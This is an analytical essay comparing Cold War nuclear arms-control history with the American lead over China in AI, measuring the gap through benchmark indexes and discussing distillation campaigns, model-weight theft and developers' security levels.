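India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed halting nuclear tests in 1954, after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The American government was divided. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing to preserve American superiority, according to the National Security Archive. But by November 1961 Glenn Seaborg, the commission's new chairman, thought the Soviets had apparently caught up in parts of hydrogen bomb technology, according to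 the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*.

The test-ban talks stalled for years over inspection. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators left underground tests, the hardest to detect, out of the treaty and finished it in Moscow in under two weeks. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could monitor from outside the others' territory. Fermi and Rabi had suggested relying on the same kind of monitoring in 1949, when an agreement might still have prevented the hydrogen bomb.

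The Non-Proliferation Treaty committed countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. It is weaker evidence about bargaining after a lead has gone, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb and wanted to keep other countries from getting it. Much of the work was agreeing on a text that those countries would sign.

SALT I is the strongest evidence that a leader can still reach a deal after its rival has caught up. In this case, the American lead was an obstacle to agreement. In January 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of strategic missiles. The Soviets, who were far behind, rejected a freeze that would have made American superiority permanent. Johnson tried again in December 1966. At their meeting the following summer, the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, changed the subject whenever Johnson raised strategic weapons. Kieninger writes that the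 Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only once they had reached parity. They were close to it by November 1969, when the talks began.

SALT I consisted of a treaty limiting missile defences to two sites in each country and a five-year agreement freezing the number of missile launchers. The Americans accepted a freeze that left the Soviets with about 1,600 land-based launchers to their own 1,054 because they were counting on MIRVs to make up the difference.

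None of the three agreements made the United States or the Soviet Union give up a kind of weapon it already had. The two countries kept testing underground, and they built thousands more warheads after SALT I. An offer made before a weapon exists can aim to prevent it, as Bush's would have. No later agreement of the period prevented the hydrogen bomb or MIRVs.

Turning such an offer into a detailed treaty also takes more time than these leads allowed. Even SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate, more than three times as long as the nine-month lead in hydrogen bombs. If the two countries had begun negotiating a MIRV ban when SALT opened and taken as long, they would have signed it a year before the first Soviet MIRV test but almost two years after the Americans had finished their own tests.

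Governments can agree to pause much faster. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests from 31 October if the Soviets did the same. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped, without a treaty or inspectors. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, nearly two years before the test ban treaty was ready to sign.

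## Measuring the American lead in AI, 2023–2026

Researchers estimate the length of the American lead in AI from test results, because no single event marks its end. Judging by Epoch AI's published scores, Chinese developers have taken four to nine months to match each American record since September 2024, and six and a half months on average. Estimates for individual models and particular kinds of test range from under two months to about ten.

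### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. To build its index, the ECI, Epoch AI therefore fits one statistical model to the results of many benchmarks. Each AI model gets an ability, C, each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, and the formula predicts the score:

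score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The steeper the benchmark's slope, the faster scores rise with ability. Fitting the abilities, difficulties and slopes to all the known results at once makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

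The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a difference in points converts roughly into months. At that rate, a follower eight points down is about seven months behind. Dividing the difference in points by the leader's speed gives the backward-looking gap, and dividing it by the follower's speed forecasts the forward-looking one.

Most researchers skip this conversion and look up when the leader first had the score that the follower has now. For example, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its own service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later. In a reply in the LessWrong thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), StanislavKrym gave the model's ECI score as 162 and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that score on 23 April, which makes the gap exactly six months.

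The data that Epoch AI used on 1 September make the size of the gap less certain. GPT-5.5 Pro then scored 161.71, which rounds to 162 but is below it. The first American model above 162 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June and scored 162.48. The gap is four and a half months if counted from that date. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier also crosses 162 around 10 June. But Epoch AI re-estimates old scores whenever it adds new results, and it had already raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score from 159.35 in May, so GPT-5.5 Pro may well have been above 162 by November. A fair estimate of the gap is four and a half to six months.

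Even that range understates the uncertainty. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro's score runs from 159.0 to 164.9, and the frontier takes about five months to rise by those 5.9 points.

The gap for the same model is much smaller on other indexes. Raschka used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. His figure of 64 days counts from that release to the publication of Kimi's weights. The gap is 52 days if counted to 23 October, when customers could first use the model. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the firm's main index. It ranked ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

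### The main estimates

The longest comparison of the two countries, by Epoch AI, runs from 2023 to December 2025. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model to date and measured how long it had been since the leading American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

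In October 2025 Epoch AI also found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. This is half the Chinese figure for nearly the same period, partly because Meta's Llama models were open but American, and the largest of them briefly matched the best closed model in mid-2024. The estimate is also lower because Epoch AI ignored differences that were not statistically significant.

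The second choice, when to count an open model as level with a closed one, affects the estimate considerably. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a gap of four months by counting the open model as level unless the closed one was clearly better. Requiring the open model to score higher raised the estimate to six months.

CAISI, which tests models for the US government, uses a simpler version of the same statistical model that omits the slopes. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and gave each field equal weight. CAISI concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Each additional 200 points on CAISI's scale triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the newest American model, scored 1,260,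 so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high.

In July 2026 the US and British governments jointly judged that Kimi K3 was about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire himself estimated that China was six to eight months behind in AI generally. In October, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*. Its score matched what closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

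| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | open and closed models since 2023 | 3.5 (1.1–5.3) |
| Epoch AI | data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 (4–14) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | open and closed models since January 2026 | 4, or 6 under the strict rule |
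| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| US and British governments | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, cyber only | about 6 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6–7 |
| ECI scores, as worked out above | October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and American models | 4.5–6 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 2 at release of the weights, 3 by 3 December |

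### How long each American record stood

The scores that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026 also show how long it took a Chinese model to match each American record, the AI counterpart to the 49 months of the atomic monopoly. The table lists each American record with the first Chinese model to equal or beat it. The records run from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length, to April 2026. The last two rows use the score of 162 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

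| American record | Released | First Chinese match | Released | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 4 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 9 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 8 |
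| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 6 |

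The first six records lasted 6.7 months on average and the last six lasted 6.3, so there is hardly any trend. Errors in the scores could put each row off by a couple of months. The main exception among earlier models is GPT-4, which no Chinese model matched for 18 months by the same strict rule.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, see a much clearer trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras and test each era's models on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. They find that with each new era, open models take about half as long to catch up with the era's first closed model. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of models that act as agents.

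Three eras provide little evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which model marks the start of the last one. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. Open models took six months to match it, so if the last era starts with GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed American models by either two months or eight, depending on who tested it. DeepSeek's published results showed it to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on Artificial Analysis's main index, gives a similar lag of 2.2 months. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, found a lag of eight months.

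CAISI found little difference between the models on well-known tests. On problems from a mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models DeepSeek had compared it with, scored 92. DeepSeek's model fell behind on tasks that developers could not easily prepare their models for. One was PortBench, a test CAISI keeps private, in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

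A comparison of 17 benchmarks in spring 2026 also found open models further behind on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six). The most likely explanation is that their developers tune them harder to the public tests, which Epoch AI thinks also makes its own estimate of the gap too small. Private tests may overstate the gap, though, because outside testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the questions secret, and a faulty set-up there lowers the score. CAISI guarded against this by running the weights itself and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results. Private tests are probably still the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

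Even so, the eight-month gap was DeepSeek's, and China's may have been smaller. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ECI score, just below GPT-5's, is consistent with CAISI's finding. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher. The first American model to outscore Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old.

The measured gap also depends on which subjects are tested. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's main index, and Chinese models are strongest on these. Kimi K3 was only about 1.5 months behind on that index. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, looked at 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures separately. The lag of open models had shrunk from 15 months to one or two in coding, but had grown somewhat on most of the other measures. The average lag had stayed just under five months.

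Stanford University's 2026 AI Index goes further than any of these estimates and calls the gap between the two countries "effectively closed" on a leaderboard. That may be right about the leaderboard, but a leaderboard only compares models' scores on one day, and a small difference in score can still take months to make up. Where the best models all score close to 100 percent, as they do on many mathematics tests, the scores hardly distinguish them.

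The relevant lead therefore depends on the offer. If the United States wanted to bargain over restraint in AI hacking, the lead would be the six to seven months measured on cyber tests. For everyday coding, it would be much shorter.

### Models that companies hold back

All these estimates date an American model from its release, but its developer has had it for longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, as scaling01 points out. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners on 7 April. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, probably a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview, to the public.

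The true lead is the gap between the two release dates, plus the time the American developer held its model back, minus the time the Chinese developer held back its own. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is counted as equal to Fable 5, the gap between releases is four and a half months. Measured from February, when Anthropic was already using the stronger model, the lead is eight months. Moonshot's own delay would reduce this, but its length isn't public. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the gap.

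Held-back models affect only some estimates of the lead. Mythos Preview did not change the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3, because Kimi K3 was far below its level and released American models had passed Kimi K3's score months before. Mythos Preview did immediately lengthen the forward-looking gap, because Chinese developers had further to go than the public models indicated.

The part of the American lead that comes from unreleased models may have grown by November 2026. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. Neither company has published scores that would let outsiders estimate this gap in months, and nobody outside China has comparable information about unreleased Chinese models. Long delays before release are also not new, as GPT-4 shows. Unreleased models make the lead longer than public data suggest, but they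 don't show that it is growing unless American release delays are getting longer.

The two governments may therefore estimate the American lead differently. American officials can ask the companies what their best models can do. Officials in Beijing have to infer this from what the companies release, unless they have spies inside the companies, and may underestimate the lead.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

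In April 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would "likely match" American model capabilities that year. It argued that parity would matter less than the American advantage in computing power and might not last. The prediction was wrong as measured by the ECI. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed the score of OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the American lead was eight and a half months.

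*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters also published in 2025, was much more accurate. It puts the best Chinese company about six months behind the American leader in mid-2026. The Chinese come within two months only later in the story, after stealing an American model. The actual gap on the ECI was about six and a half months on 30 June 2026, and Kimi K3 cut it to about five on 16 July.

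Four days after Kimi K3 appeared, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". If they meant that the gap would soon be only weeks long, Raschka's index nearly supports their view, but the ECI does not. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about nine weeks behind when its weights were released.

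The most precise forecast came from a post by Dborin around June 2026, which extended a straight line through the lag of open models on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't believe the forecast and used the 18 separate measures to show why the line was a poor guide. On 3 December the lag was still three months by Raschka's count. It was smaller on the index Dborin had used, where one American model was still ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

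One forecast may have erred in the other direction. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would reach the level of Mythos Preview, which then scored about 161 on the ECI, on 23 December, with a 90 percent chance of it happening between 7 November and late February. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on 23 October, two weeks before that range began. But Epoch AI had raised its score for Fable 5 by about two points since the forecast. If Mythos Preview's score should be raised by as much, it was still slightly ahead, and the forecast may yet prove right.

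The atomic forecasts after mid-1946 all overestimated the American lead. The AI forecasts were more mixed, but their clearest mistakes were predictions that China would catch up too soon. This may be partly because RAND's prediction and the talk of "weeks" each followed a strong Chinese release that had just brought the gap to a low point. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and RAND made its prediction three months later. The talk of "weeks" came within days of Kimi K3's release.

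In 2026 the American lead looks shorter than it is, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models while American companies keep theirs back. Secrecy had the opposite effect with the atomic bomb, when Stalin hid Soviet progress and Americans overestimated their lead.

The AI forecasts missed by months and the atomic ones by years, but the errors were about as large relative to the length of the leads. RAND's error of eight and a half months was longer than the average American record has lasted. The CIA's most probable date for the Soviet bomb was 46 months too late, and the American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months.

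## Distillation, or training on a leader's outputs

Chinese companies have kept close to the American frontier partly through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Anthropic attributes more than 44 million exchanges with its Claude models to four of these companies. It is much less certain how many months this has saved China. American officials call distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but several researchers who know the technique well think it helps without explaining most of China's progress.

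### How distillation works

The name "distillation" comes from a 2015 paper by three Google researchers. In their method, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to each possible answer. Companies still use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the loss of performance as minimal.

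A rival can't use the original method, because companies don't show customers the necessary probabilities. It has to send the teacher many prompts, collect the written answers, throw out the bad ones and train the student to predict the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

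Answers are more useful for distillation if they include the reasoning behind them. Sunny Cheung, a researcher who studied Chinese military papers on distillation, says getting a model to give the right output is fairly easy but teaching it the reasoning behind the answer is "much harder", according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from customers by default, and Google began hiding Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation.

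Distilled answers are most useful in the middle of training, after a model has learned to predict general text, when its developers fine-tune it on good examples of the work they want it to do. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. A model that never succeeds can't learn this way, but fine-tuning it first on distilled answers can help it begin to succeed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes this point in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, using as an example a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead.

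Distillation can't replace the last stage of training, because there a model has to learn from its own attempts. Developers also need varied tasks and a way of marking answers that the model can't cheat. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that these tasks and marking methods are the real bottlenecks, and that each company has to build its own. Fine-tuning on another model's answers can unexpectedly make the student worse, depending on the teacher, and Lambert says the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one. A distiller also never obtains the teacher's weights, so it can't copy the whole model.

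Distillation is cheap because another company has already paid for the discovery. American developers spend heavily on experts in fields such as medicine and finance, who solve problems and write down their reasoning. A Chinese company can ask an American model for the answers. It pays for each hard question once and can reuse the answer, as a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters. This also uses American chips to produce the company's training data. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert writes that getting access to a banned AI service is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips.

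### The reports of 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around the restriction. In June it told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 more between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

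| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | software engineering, long tasks, reasoning as an agent |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding as an agent, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning as an agent, coding, data analysis, operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, marking answers, inoffensive replies on politically sensitive topics |

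In its October paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, put the total at 44.8 million exchanges or more. It stresses that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has checked the counts independently. The true total could well be higher, since the figures cover only the activity that one American company noticed. Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible. In Moonshot's case, it matched data from the requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

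Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies of distillation, the four that Anthropic had already accused plus StepFun and Z.ai. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, since 2024. CyberScoop reports that the agencies concluded from the scale of the effort that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

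For their investigation of 17 November, Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that companies had built software to automate it. The government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but didn't tell companies to distil American models.

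This is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but weaker evidence about the frontier, because the papers Reuters describes mostly used older models to train small ones. In February 2026, for instance, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to help a small model organise programming work. The best Chinese models were well ahead of GPT-4o by then, so such work makes AI cheaper to run without narrowing the American lead.

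### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly found in November that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. Anthropic wrote more cautiously that Chinese advances depend on such abilities "in significant part". Anthropic has an interest in the question, since it competes with these developers and supports export controls on chips.

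If the officials are right, the lead should grow quickly once American companies cut off the distillers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Ahmed names a crackdown on distillation, along with export controls, as one reason Chinese models may fall further behind.

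Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disagrees with the officials. She told the Senate in April that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is probably not the main reason they follow so closely. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies' work told Reuters that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. The Zyphra researcher doubts that losing access would massively hamper the Chinese companies.

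The best technical evidence for this view is an experiment by DeepSeek. While developing R1, DeepSeek also trained a version by reinforcement learning alone, without first giving the model any examples of reasoning. The method was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly, but it learned to reason. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, and Lambert expects distillation's contribution to keep shrinking.

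Nobody has a good estimate of that contribution in months. The closest is Lambert's estimate of the amount of text involved. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, most of it MiniMax's. For comparison, he and his colleagues fine-tuned an American open model, Olmo 3, on about 20 billion. He concluded that the two companies had taken enough to improve their models meaningfully, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. On the same assumption, Alibaba's campaign would have produced roughly 290 to 720 billion tokens.

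This estimate is weak because the length of an exchange is a guess and the amount of text is a poor measure of how much a student model learned from it. Lambert himself doubts that the benefit could easily be expressed as a change in the time China needs to catch up.

A comparison of the Chinese companies suggests that other things mattered more. MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot, and Moonshot had over twenty times as many as DeepSeek. Yet Moonshot and DeepSeek have both produced models that were the first in China to match an American record on the ECI since September 2024, and MiniMax hasn't. The comparison is rough, because the companies may have distilled other models too. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

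The timing also suggests that distillation alone doesn't determine the size of the gap between the best American and Chinese models. By SCSP's approximate figures, the gap shrank from 26 points on the ECI in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. It then grew to 9 by November 2025, although the American agencies say the distillation continued throughout. SCSP warns that such scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering.

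Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out five weeks after Claude Fable 5, which Lambert thinks was too soon for K3 to have been trained on Fable 5's outputs. If he is right, Moonshot came within about five months of the frontier without using the strongest public American model, though it could still have trained K3 on the outputs of earlier ones.

Some Chinese companies probably need distillation more than others. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, written after visits to most of the leading Chinese developers, argues that independent companies such as Moonshot distill because they don't have enough good training data. Developers inside large technology groups such as Alibaba can use data from the rest of the business. But Anthropic's figures for Alibaba are nearly twice those for the three independent companies combined, so at least one large company apparently found distillation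 worth a great deal of effort, even though it may have been able to manage without it.

How long a complete cut-off would hurt Chinese companies depends on how soon they could find other data. The Zyphra researcher points out that China has plenty of experts who could write it. Interconnected found no developed industry there to organise and pay them, and one Chinese team tried local suppliers and found the quality poor. Both sources expect Chinese companies to solve the problem if they have to, since writing training data takes skilled people and money but no scarce equipment. A slowdown of some months is therefore more plausible than a lasting one.

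American companies also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at the start of fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. China's commerce ministry has used this to accuse Washington of double standards, in a statement carried in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The legal positions differ, because Moonshot publishes its models' weights for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. The borrowing also does little for the American lead, which depends on closed models that are already ahead of the Chinese ones.

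### Countermeasures and their limits

American developers look for patterns of use that suggest someone is collecting training data, and they share what they find with one another and the government. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on new customers and is trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

These defences make distillation harder, but probably can't stop it. A single request from a distiller can look just like one from an ordinary customer, and distillers replace the accounts they lose. Toner points out that stricter rules also catch legitimate users. Lambert thinks blocking distillation completely is almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would do far more. Chip controls would also limit distillation, because a company needs advanced chips to train on the answers it has collected.

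Leaders have limited legal means of stopping distillation. It isn't illegal in itself, and the American companies treat these campaigns as breaches of their terms of service. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the industry's own defences are necessary but not enough, and that the government should step in.

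Diplomacy has achieved little so far. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials said they were open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments. In September China's commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

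### Holding back a model

Rivals can't distil a model until someone outside the developer can use it, so the surest defence is to delay its release or give it only to trusted customers. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Alibaba's campaign took place during that restriction, so it presumably had to rely on weaker Claude models. Anthropic still warned in its letter that distillation would help China reach the level of Mythos Preview sooner.

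A leader that delays a model's release can gain at most the time that distillation would have saved a follower. Suppose a follower would need nine months to match a new model by itself, but only six months from the day it could start distilling it. If the leader releases the model as soon as it is finished, the follower catches up after six months. A two-month delay makes that eight months, and a three-month delay makes it nine. Any further delay gains nothing, because the follower can match the model in nine months without distillation. If Toner and Lambert are right about distillation, the gain is modest. It is smaller still if the follower can learn much of what it needs from older models already on sale.

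But each month of delay costs the developer more, because it has paid to train a model that it can't yet sell while Chinese companies offer customers cheaper alternatives. A developer could instead offer its best model only inside its own products and stop selling other companies access to build on it. Lambert thinks some may do this, but he doesn't expect any leading company to do so soon.

The extra months matter most when the offer concerns one particular ability, such as hacking, that the leader has only in an unreleased model. Once that model goes on sale, rivals can start learning from it within a day, as MiniMax did. To use the extra months, the American government would have to know the developer's planned release date and make its offer well before then, or persuade the developer to delay the release.

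## Stolen and openly released model weights

A company that obtains the weights of a leader's model has the model itself, whereas distillation gives it only the model's answers. The leader immediately loses its monopoly on everything that model can do. Theft would give part of the American lead to one rival, probably in secret, while publication lets anyone download the model. The strongest published models are Chinese, so publication has so far mainly increased the number of parties that an agreement would have to cover, and has done less to shorten the American lead.

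### What a thief gets

A thief can run or adapt a stolen model at once, but one who steals only methods, such as a cheaper way of training, still has to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), argues that stolen methods help a thief build models for years, but only if the thief has the compute, data and engineers to use them. The study's example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who had stolen this technique before its inventors published it could have improved every model they later trained.

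Methods are especially valuable to a country that is short of chips. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a follower that stole eight months' worth of methods could reach the same performance with about half the compute. But some methods are worth stealing only for a few weeks, because other developers find them independently.

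Model weights and methods are both easy to carry. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three hours. A method can be much smaller. Experts at a RAND workshop said that the central idea behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

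Stolen model weights are much more useful than the drawings Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union. The Soviets still had to make plutonium, and they tested their first bomb about four years after Fuchs described the American one. A thief with model weights needs only computers to run them, and China has these, though fewer than the United States.

| What changes hands | What the recipient still needs | Who has the capability afterwards |
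|---|---|---|
| Drawings of an atomic bomb | uranium, reactors, plutonium | one more country, years later |
| Stolen AI methods | compute, data, engineers | one more developer, after it has trained a model |
| Stolen weights | computers to run the model | the thief, at once |
| Published weights | computers to run the model | anyone who downloads them, at once |

Stealing a model doesn't keep the thief even with the leader for long. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and a Chinese company copies it in March. The American lead with that model lasts two months. If the American company finishes a better model in September and guards it successfully, the Chinese company has to match it through its own work.

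The thief would have a better starting point, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The thief could also distil the model in the original way, using the full probabilities that companies hide from their customers. A single theft could therefore shorten the next gap too, but nobody can say by how much.

### How well developers guard their weights

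*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, introduced the standard way of describing a developer's defences. It identifies 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose head co-authored the report. It also defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could withstand. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 is for a developer that a state has made its priority target.

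Developers don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, an undated talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. If that is right, most of them could struggle to stop a capable insider, and none could count on stopping a determined state. Level 5 may not yet be ready for companies to adopt. A group called the SL5 Task Force has been doing research and building prototypes to turn it into a usable standard, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

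In October 2026, Parrack wrote in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that American developers were still not on track to withstand an attack by a state. He cites RAND's 2024 report for this, so his warning adds little new evidence about their defences. He also calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could take much or all of it overnight. That goes too far, because the lead is real until China steals it, but he is right that the United States can't rely on it.

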